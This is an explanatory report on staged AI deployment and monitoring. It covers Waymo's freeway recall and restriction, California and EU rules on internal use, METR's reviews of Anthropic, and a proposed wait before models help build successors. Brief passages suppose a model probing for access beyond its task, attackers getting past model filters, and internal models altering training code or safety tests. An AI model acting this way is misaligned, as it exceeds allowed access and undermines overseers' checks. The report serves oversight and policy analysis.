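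Different ways of keeping a step small produce different evidence. A silent run does not harm patients and can provide thousands of representative cases, but it cannot show how people respond.

Releasing the system to a random share of traffic shows how typical users respond. The developer should randomly assign users or hospitals rather than single requests, because one person's requests are not independent. A small share can still miss problems that appear only at scale, such as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests.

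Selected users can give informed consent and tend to report problems more carefully than the public, but they are rarely typical. The hospital's three partners would probably be keen on the tool and have staff with time for it. An overcrowded department that buys it later may get worse results.

### California's permits for self-driving cars

California law requires these steps for autonomous vehicles. Under the current rules, announced in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

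| Vehicle | Test miles with a safety driver | Test miles without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-driving car | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 |

For trucks, up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase can come from other states. The rules opened California to heavy self-driving trucks for the first time. According to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

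The required miles provide very little evidence about crash rates. By the rule of three, a car that drove all 100,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For deaths, the upper bound would be more than 2,700 times the human rate. Adding the two phases together also favors the car, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes in the first phase.

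The miles work better as a minimum amount of practice than as proof of safety, so most of the argument for safety has to come from elsewhere. A company must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Under an older federal scheme, companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment, and the regulator neither approved nor commented on it.

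The DMV grants a deployment permit if testing convinces it that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. A company knows how many test miles it needs but not how safe its cars have to be. This lets the DMV refuse a car that has met every numerical requirement, but it also lets the DMV approve a weak one under pressure.

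Access widens in steps even after commercial deployment begins, because a permit covers only certain conditions. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which a company needs new approval, including new areas, new types of road, different hours and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, the company must then drive at least 25,000 more test miles and update its safety case.

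Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own rules. After the DMV approved changes to Waymo's operating conditions in November 2025, Waymo still had to submit its updated documents to the commission.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's move onto freeways is a good test of whether these steps can be reversed. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes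 prioritised avoiding another hazard.

Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a spokesperson said that the cars posed an imminent hazard and that restrictions and fixes made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

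The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the California order does not cover. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas. Rides on ordinary streets continued. Potter reports that Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, in effect returning to an earlier stage. According to KQED, the California order also covers tests, so some of this testing may be limited to other states.

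The decision to resume was the weak point. To show that a fix works, Waymo has to count construction zones instead of miles. If a car meets a closed construction zone once every 10,000 freeway miles, a million miles without a failure include only 100 such zones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 100 zones. The 25,000 miles that California now requires for a new type of road would include two or three. A better test would send the cars past hundreds of staged closures on a test track and in simulation, and then past real ones with a specialist at the wheel.

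The DMV has asked for proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. It has not said how many trials without a failure would be enough.

### Selected users of a frontier model

Limited release works differently for a general-purpose model. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Before general release, the developer gives 40 security companies access for four weeks so they can repair their own systems. The companies run 80,000 tasks, and the model never acts outside the limits of a task.

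By the rule of three, the rate of such actions is below about 1 in 27,000. But each company has its own tools, permissions and instructions, and a model that behaves well in one company's setup may do so every time it runs there. If the setup determines the outcome, the trial has only 40 independent results, and up to about 7% of future customers could have a setup in which the model causes trouble.

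The trial also provides almost no evidence about misuse, because the developer chose companies with no wish to attack anyone. A criminal might get past the model's filters on the first day of general release. The developer needs separate evidence, such as attempts by hired experts to defeat the filters. Jones and colleagues' method could help estimate how the results would change with many more attempts, if the experts' requests resemble those of real attackers.

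The limited release still gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn which tasks lead the model to probe for access it should not have. It is also easy to reverse while the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can cut off a customer within minutes. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot get them back. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before adding another hundred customers.

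### What a gate should specify

A gate is useful only if the people running it have decided beforehand what would make them say no. They need to specify the evidence, the threshold it must meet, who decides and how to return to the previous stage. The table shows a possible gate for the hospital tool, between daily use in its own emergency department and release to the three partner hospitals.

| Part of the gate | What the hospital writes down in advance |
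|---|---|
| Evidence | Outcomes for 10,000 consecutive patients, and the share of planted errors that nurses catch |
| Threshold | No more serious harm from misranking than before the tool, overall and among older patients |
| Decision-maker | A senior doctor who does not work for the data team and can see all the records |
| Way back | A switch that hides the rankings, a list of events that trigger it, and nurses who can rank patients without help |

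Setting the threshold is the hardest part. If the hospital required that the tool harm none of the 10,000 patients, a tool with the hypothetical harm rate in production of 1 in 4,000 would pass only about 8% of the time. Whether that requirement is too strict depends on how many patients nurses harm by misranking them without the tool, so the hospital has to measure this before it introduces the tool. Kalra and Paddock use the same logic when they compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

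Developers can also weaken a threshold by repeating the test until the system passes. Suppose a system fails 6 times in 10,000 uses and must complete 5,000 trials without a failure. It has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes a small repair after each failed attempt and none of the repairs work, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. The developer should therefore report every attempt and show separately that each repair fixes the failure it was meant to fix.

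California's rules describe the required evidence in detail and give the decision to a public authority, but they leave the threshold open. They are unusually flexible about how access can be scaled back. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, limit its hours, areas or types of road, or require a driver in the car again. The company must submit data on how it fixed the problem before a restriction is lifted. A regulator that can only ban a service entirely may hesitate to act, whereas stopping Waymo's freeway rides left its other rides running.

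### Early users and commercial pressure

When access widens in steps, the first users carry the risk for everyone else. They use the system when its developers know least about it, and later users benefit from the repairs. This is an objection to the approach, but releasing the system to everyone at once would expose the first users and many more people to the same faults.

Early users can also be safer than later ones if they have extra protection, as in the hospital's pilot, but such a pilot is a poor guide to the risk in production. The hospital can reduce this problem by removing the extra checks while there are still few patients. With 1,000 patients at the production rate of 1 harm in 4,000 patients, it would expect 0.25 harms and begin to learn how nurses behave without those checks.

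The objection is stronger when the people at risk are not users, like the construction workers on Route 101, who did not agree to the risk or benefit from early rides. A gate should set a separate limit for risk to bystanders and require the developer to compensate anyone its system injures. California does at least require companies to prove they can pay damages.

Another objection is that commercial pressure keeps companies from returning to an earlier stage. Once a company has customers and has told investors about its growth, going back is expensive, and managers may explain each failure as an exception. Waymo called the November incidents "largely isolated", although similar ones had led to a recall five months earlier. California's deployment permits also stay valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the company gives them up, so the regulator has to make the case for going back.

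The freeway case is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Waymo paused its rides before the June recall, and in November it also stopped in states that had not ordered it to. The DMV's restriction took effect six days after the cars entered the construction zone on Route 101. A company can ask for a hearing, but asking does not by itself suspend the order. Waymo had other reasons to cooperate, since it needs the same regulator's approval for every new area. A developer with no regulator to satisfy may behave differently.

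If permission for each step expired after six months, the system would return to the earlier stage unless the developer showed that it still met the threshold. But a sudden expiry could be dangerous at the hospital, because nurses who have relied on the tool for two years may be slow at ranking patients without it. The hospital would have to practise working without the tool, for example by switching it off for one planned shift a month with extra staff on duty.

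## Use inside the developer's own organisation

The hospital's own emergency department uses the triage tool every day before any partner hospital gets it. AI companies also tend to use new models internally first. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal memo for Apollo Research, Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The memo defines internal deployment, or internal use, as making a model or system available only within the organisation that developed it. The company may later release the model to the public, or may never release it.

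### Studying a model and relying on it

Whether internal use is testing or deployment depends on what staff do with the output. Engineers are testing a new model when they give it 500 software faults that they have already repaired, then score and delete its answers. If the model repairs a new fault and the engineers add the repair to the code that trains the company's next model, they are relying on its output, which makes this deployment even though no customer has access.

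Some internal uses combine testing and deployment. Staff may try a new model on their own work for a week and report what goes wrong. The company may call this a test, but code the model wrote stays in the company's software afterwards, so an assessor should treat it as deployment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Companies can also use models for legal or personnel work, but Pistillo considers AI research one of the most important and potentially worrying uses, because the model helps to design, train or improve its successors.

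### How the risks differ from those of public release

| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Employees the company knows | Anyone, including attackers |
| Access | Possibly the company's code, computers and next model | Mostly the customer's own files and accounts |
| Safeguards | Often fewer filters, so that staff can do research | The product's standard filters and limits |
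| Model | The newest, including some the company never releases | A version the company chose to release |
| Who can notice a problem | Staff and any evaluators the company lets in | Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators as well |

When a developer uses a model internally, misuse by strangers is a smaller problem than harm from the model's own behaviour, because the company chooses who has access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour as less likely in outside use than in internal use.

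Internal use can expose many people to a model's errors even when the model has few users. An error that a model introduces into a customer's website usually damages only that website, but an error in the code that trains or tests the next model could affect everyone who later uses that model. The developer might also fail to notice the error if it is in the code used to look for problems.

Outsiders find it harder to judge even how fast AI is improving when they can't see the models a developer uses internally. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

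### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo argues that it can still apply, and his main argument has six premises:

1. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU.
2. The provider can be based anywhere.
3. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
4. The definition of an AI system is the same whether its users are staff or customers.
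5. Duties on general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
6. Companies usually build the models they use internally into systems, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.

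The first four premises imply that the Act covers an internal system if the company's EU staff use it. The last two extend this conclusion to the model inside the system.

Premises 5 and 6 matter most in practice. The Act does not list writing code as a high-risk use, so applying it to an internal coding agent as a system would add few duties. The strict duties apply to the model inside the agent.

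Premise 5 is the weakest part of Pistillo's argument. It relies on Recital 97, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Article 3(63) excludes unreleased research models and prototypes. Recital 97 also makes an exception for a company's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not answer it. A company could say that its coding agent fits the exception, and the Commission could reply that the agent writes the software behind the company's main product. The Commission seems to have the better argument once a model helps to build a successor that the company plans to sell.

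Pistillo gives three other ways the Act could apply to internal use. A company could become a deployer under the Act if its staff in the EU use an internal system. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that is used in the EU, such as research results sent from California to an office in Paris. The third way depends on reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading may stretch the phrase beyond its natural meaning and would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

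He also concedes that nobody knows how authorities will interpret "in the Union". A company might try to stay outside the Act by keeping its strongest model and all its outputs away from its European offices.

### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) separately exempts work on a system before its release or first use. A company could argue that Article 2(6) covers a model it uses for AI research.

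Pistillo considers the exemption narrow because "sole purpose" excludes a model that also writes code for products, and because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, and separately covers developing a product or scaling up its production.

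For AI, this suggests looking at the scale and purpose of the research. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, would count as science. Using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The particle physics laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale, and under EU data protection law, research is a broad category that includes privately funded work. Purpose is no clearer a test, because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in the next product. The words "systems or models" also leave open what happens when a company puts a general-purpose model into a system built only for research.

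Pistillo's reading is plausible, but a developer cannot know whether a court would accept it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memo, also calls the question open.

### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

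The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 thus gives a public authority some information about models the public has never seen. But it sets no pass mark and requires no outside test or official approval before internal use begins. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company says publicly.

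Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on models. As Pistillo explains, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

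Signatories also write a Model Report for the AI Office. It must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI systems.

As written, the Code is stricter than SB 53 because signatories should not use a model whose risk is unacceptable. However, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. If a company never releases a model, the AI Office may never get a report on it, unless internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

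### What three companies assess

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rules that reach internal use, but the rules start at different points.

| Company | What it assesses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmful behaviour by the model, and how much AI speeds up the company's research | In a review before internal deployment, then in risk reports that also cover unreleased models |
| OpenAI | Dangerous capabilities, including those of major agents that only its staff use | When an agent is a substantial advance, with alignment tests and monitoring during internal use |
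| Google DeepMind | Whether risks are acceptable in a model that can greatly accelerate or automate AI research | Before large-scale internal use, once the model reaches that level |

The entry for OpenAI combines its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with its safeguards from November 2026. The entry for Google DeepMind describes its framework of September 2025.

Google DeepMind's rule leaves a gap because a model can do damage in a small internal trial if it has access to the wrong files. OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness because an agent that is no more capable than the last one may still receive much wider access. Anthropic's review before internal deployment best matches when the risk begins. In all three cases, however, the company that wants to use the model also decides whether it passes.

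### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an unusually close look inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

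METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. One measure, based on a combined index of benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

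The public cannot check most of the evidence behind this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is legitimate, since a report meant to reduce risk should not help competitors speed up, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

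A twofold acceleration implies a much larger change in daily work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her simple model, progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

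Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and the assumptions behind these calculations are rough.

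In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is roughly the point where progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI.

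In its public report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

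The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, but it can decide whether a company has officially crossed its own threshold. A better rule would apply the stricter duties once the plausible range includes the threshold. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

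In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. That evidence would not exist for a model used only by its developer.

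When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, they had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. An outside review under such terms can find weak reasoning but not facts that the company left out.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

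Companies could assess a model before staff rely on it or while they use it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would favour the first option. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic's proposed speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with an experimental wait of 14 days, which applies to research on improving AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

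A fixed wait slows development only slightly while models take months to build, but slows it considerably if AI makes building them much faster. If building a model takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, the number of generations a year is at most 365/(*T* + *w*). The example below uses invented build times and assumes that each new model does all the work on its successor.

| Days to build the next model | Generations a year without a wait | With 14 days | With 90 days |
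|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. But people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

The main argument for assessing a model before internal use is that a check at public release may come too late. By then, the model may have spent months changing the company's software and training its successor. Delaying internal use also gives evaluators time to test the model. METR's assessment took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day delay but not a 14-day one. Testing a single model may take less time than studying a whole company, but two weeks leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

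An obvious objection is that these measures take time and staff. Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to at least January and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Investors seemed untroubled, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

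The larger drawback of waiting is losing ground to competitors that do not wait. A law would reduce this problem among American companies, and Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. A law would not bind developers in China, so Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips and seeking an agreement with China on safety.

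Secrecy is harder to resolve because a useful assessment needs the kind of data that Anthropic redacted, and every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should obtain METR's full report. A regulator with secure facilities could read such evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the regulator as well as the company.

A wait could also slow safety research, because researchers may need the strongest model to find flaws. Anthropic's version reduces this problem by covering only capabilities research, but the line between capabilities and safety research will not always be clear. A tool that finds errors in training code makes a model safer and also speeds up development of the next one. A company could label such work as safety research to avoid the wait.

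Others suspect that the industry's leaders want rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Writing about mandatory testing in general, saanyaojha warns in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, while smaller ones struggle to pay for them. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would answer much of this objection.

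It would not answer Karpf's question in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) of whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Writing in September, before the detailed proposal, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a reason to let a public authority set the length of the wait and the conditions for ending it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), has the opposite worry to Sacks and considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice far too weak.

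The case for assessing a model before staff rely on it is stronger than the case for a waiting period of any particular length. Without required tests, a developer might learn nothing during the wait, and if the rule covered only "much stronger" models, companies would have a reason to make many small upgrades instead. Tying the assessment to the model's level of access would be better. Staff could study a new model in isolation at once, use it for ordinary work after a short review, and let it change training code or safety tests only after outsiders had examined the evidence. Most employees would then lose little time, and the longest delay would apply to work where mistakes are hardest to undo.

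## Monitoring in live use and changes that require a new assessment

Any assessment made before people rely on a system is partly a forecast. Monitoring means collecting and reviewing data about the system while it runs, to see whether the forecast holds. The deployment stage determines what staff should look for and how quickly.

| Stage | Purpose of monitoring | Example for the hospital tool | What staff need |
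|---|---|---|---|
| Test | To stop a run | A version rebuilt as an agent tries to page a real surgeon | An alert within minutes and a rule for stopping |
| Pilot | To check a prediction | The team predicted that nurses would catch 80% of dangerous misrankings | A count to compare with the prediction |
| Production | To find what nobody predicted | Older patients at one hospital wait longer for no obvious reason | Broad data and someone with time to investigate |

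The hospital has to write down the pilot's prediction before the first patient arrives. In production, a list of expected failures is not enough. For example, few teams would have listed the image format that caused errors in the kidney model during its silent run.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in live use. It was written for NIST, the US standards agency, and is based on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It distinguishes six kinds of monitoring.

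| Kind | Question for the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still rank patients correctly? |
| Operational | Does the ranking appear within seconds, even on a busy night? |
| Human factors | Do nurses understand the rankings and still question them? |
| Security | Could someone tamper with a ranking or steal records? |
| Compliance | Does each hospital follow the law and the instructions? |
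| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients wait longer across all hospitals? |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. They also found that best practices, and even common terms, are still at an early stage. The report shows what practitioners struggle with, but it did not test any monitoring method.

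### The signals and their weaknesses

| Signal | Example | Typical delay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ages and symptoms of new arrivals | Hours | A change may be harmless |
| Outputs | Share of patients at each level | Hours | Opposite errors can cancel out |
| Overrides | A nurse changes a level | Hours | Few overrides may mean a good tool or inattentive nurses |
| Outcomes | Intensive care, surgery or death | Days to months | Some never reach the hospital's records |
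| Complaints | A family objects to a long wait | Weeks | Patients may not know that software ranked them |
| Incidents | An inquiry traces a death to a ranking | Months | Someone has to suspect the tool first |

Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the tool works but the hardest to collect. A patient with a low ranking may give up waiting and go to another hospital. Successful treatment can also make a correct ranking look wrong. If a patient at level 1 gets help at once and goes home well, the record resembles a false alarm.

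Random checks find few rare errors. If the system dangerously misranks one patient in 2,000, a doctor who reads 500 random records a month would find one such error about every four months. It is more efficient to read the record of every patient ranked at level 4 or 5 who needed intensive care or emergency surgery within three days. This still misses patients who went to other hospitals, unless those hospitals share their data.

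User feedback and incident reports have a different bias. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Incident reports over-represent dramatic cases, and one participant said that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If the tool made every older patient wait ten minutes longer, the total harm could be large, but there might be no single event to report.

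Most of these signals arise where customers use the tool, so its seller may see every ranking but never learn what happened to a patient. Rao and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere, with developers, hosts and providers each holding only part of the information.

### An unchanged model with different patients

Data drift is a change in the cases a system receives. Suppose a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year uses the tool, and a fifth of the patients are over 75. The tool dangerously misranks 0.25 in 1,000 of the younger patients and 1.5 in 1,000 of the older ones, because older patients' symptoms are often vague. The overall rate is the earlier average of 1 in 2,000. Then a new walk-in clinic nearby draws away younger patients, while new care homes send older ones.

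| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 75 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Other patients | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Dangerous misrankings over 75 | 15 | 30 |
| Dangerous misrankings among others | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total misrankings a year | 25 | 37.5 |
| Harms, if nurses catch half | 12.5 | 18.75 |

Dangerous errors rise by half, although the software is the same and works as well as before for each age group.

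Counting errors is a slow way to notice the change. Even if the hospital found every dangerous misranking, it would expect about six in a quarter before the change and about nine after it, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. An alarm that goes off at 11 or more misrankings in a quarter would give a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary quarters and would detect the change in only about a third of the quarters after it. The hospital would need almost nine months on average to detect the change, and four or five extra patients would come to harm in that time.

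The team could detect the change within days from the patients' ages, because the number of arrivals over 75 would rise from about 27 a day to about 55, far more than the usual daily variation. It could then multiply the new number of patients in each age group by that group's error rate and forecast 37.5 misrankings a year, but only if it had measured errors by age before release. If it knew only the average error rate of 1 in 2,000, it would still forecast 25.

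The outputs might not reveal the errors. If the tool puts the older patients it misjudges at level 3 or 4, along with many ordinary cases, the share of patients at each level may barely change.

The forecast also assumes that the error rate within each age group stays the same. That rate could change, because patients from care homes may be frailer than the older people who came before. A new infection could also make a mild fever a sign of imminent collapse, and the tool would then fail even though the patients arriving looked normal. Researchers call this concept drift, a change in the link between the inputs and the right answer. Staff would discover it only by checking patients' outcomes or if a nurse noticed the problem.

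### Studying usage while protecting privacy

Monitoring can itself harm people by exposing medical records and chatbot conversations, which contain things they would tell almost nobody else. Removing names does not always protect them. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user. Privacy promises to business customers can also stop a company from sharing its logs with outside investigators.

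Anthropic's Clio tool summarises how people use its Claude models without showing analysts the conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model gives each group a title and summary. Clio then drops groups that are too small and checks the remaining summaries for private information.

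Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in 2024 on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also applied it to a million real conversations, more than a tenth of which were about building websites and mobile apps. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the 94% may overstate Clio's accuracy on real ones.

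This protection makes the method better suited to finding common surprises than rare dangers. Suppose such a tool hides every group with fewer than 100 conversations. If 60 people in a million ask for help with the same new kind of fraud, analysts will never see the group. A lower limit would reveal it but also make individuals easier to identify. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio also cannot establish with certainty what a user intended, and its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

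The hospital tool needs simpler monitoring. Each hospital could send the seller weekly counts of rankings, overrides and outcomes by age group. Small numbers would again be a problem, so a doctor inside the hospital would have to review the rare cases.

### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, but providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, so a provider that only waits for complaints would not comply. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the purpose of this monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

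The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before release. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin for Annex III uses such as triage. If the tool is a medical device, its maker can add the new elements to the monitoring plan that device law already requires.

Article 72 leaves the seller dependent on its customers for data, which it says deployers "may" provide. Elsewhere the Act requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but it does not clearly oblige a hospital to send every patient's outcome. The seller should include a duty to send these outcomes in the sales contract.

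*Article 73*, also in the European Commission's edition, covers serious incidents. These are malfunctions or other incidents that directly or indirectly cause death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
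|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The reporting periods start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. These periods are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first.

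The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The seller of the triage tool could withdraw a faulty version at once to protect patients, and keep an exact copy as evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

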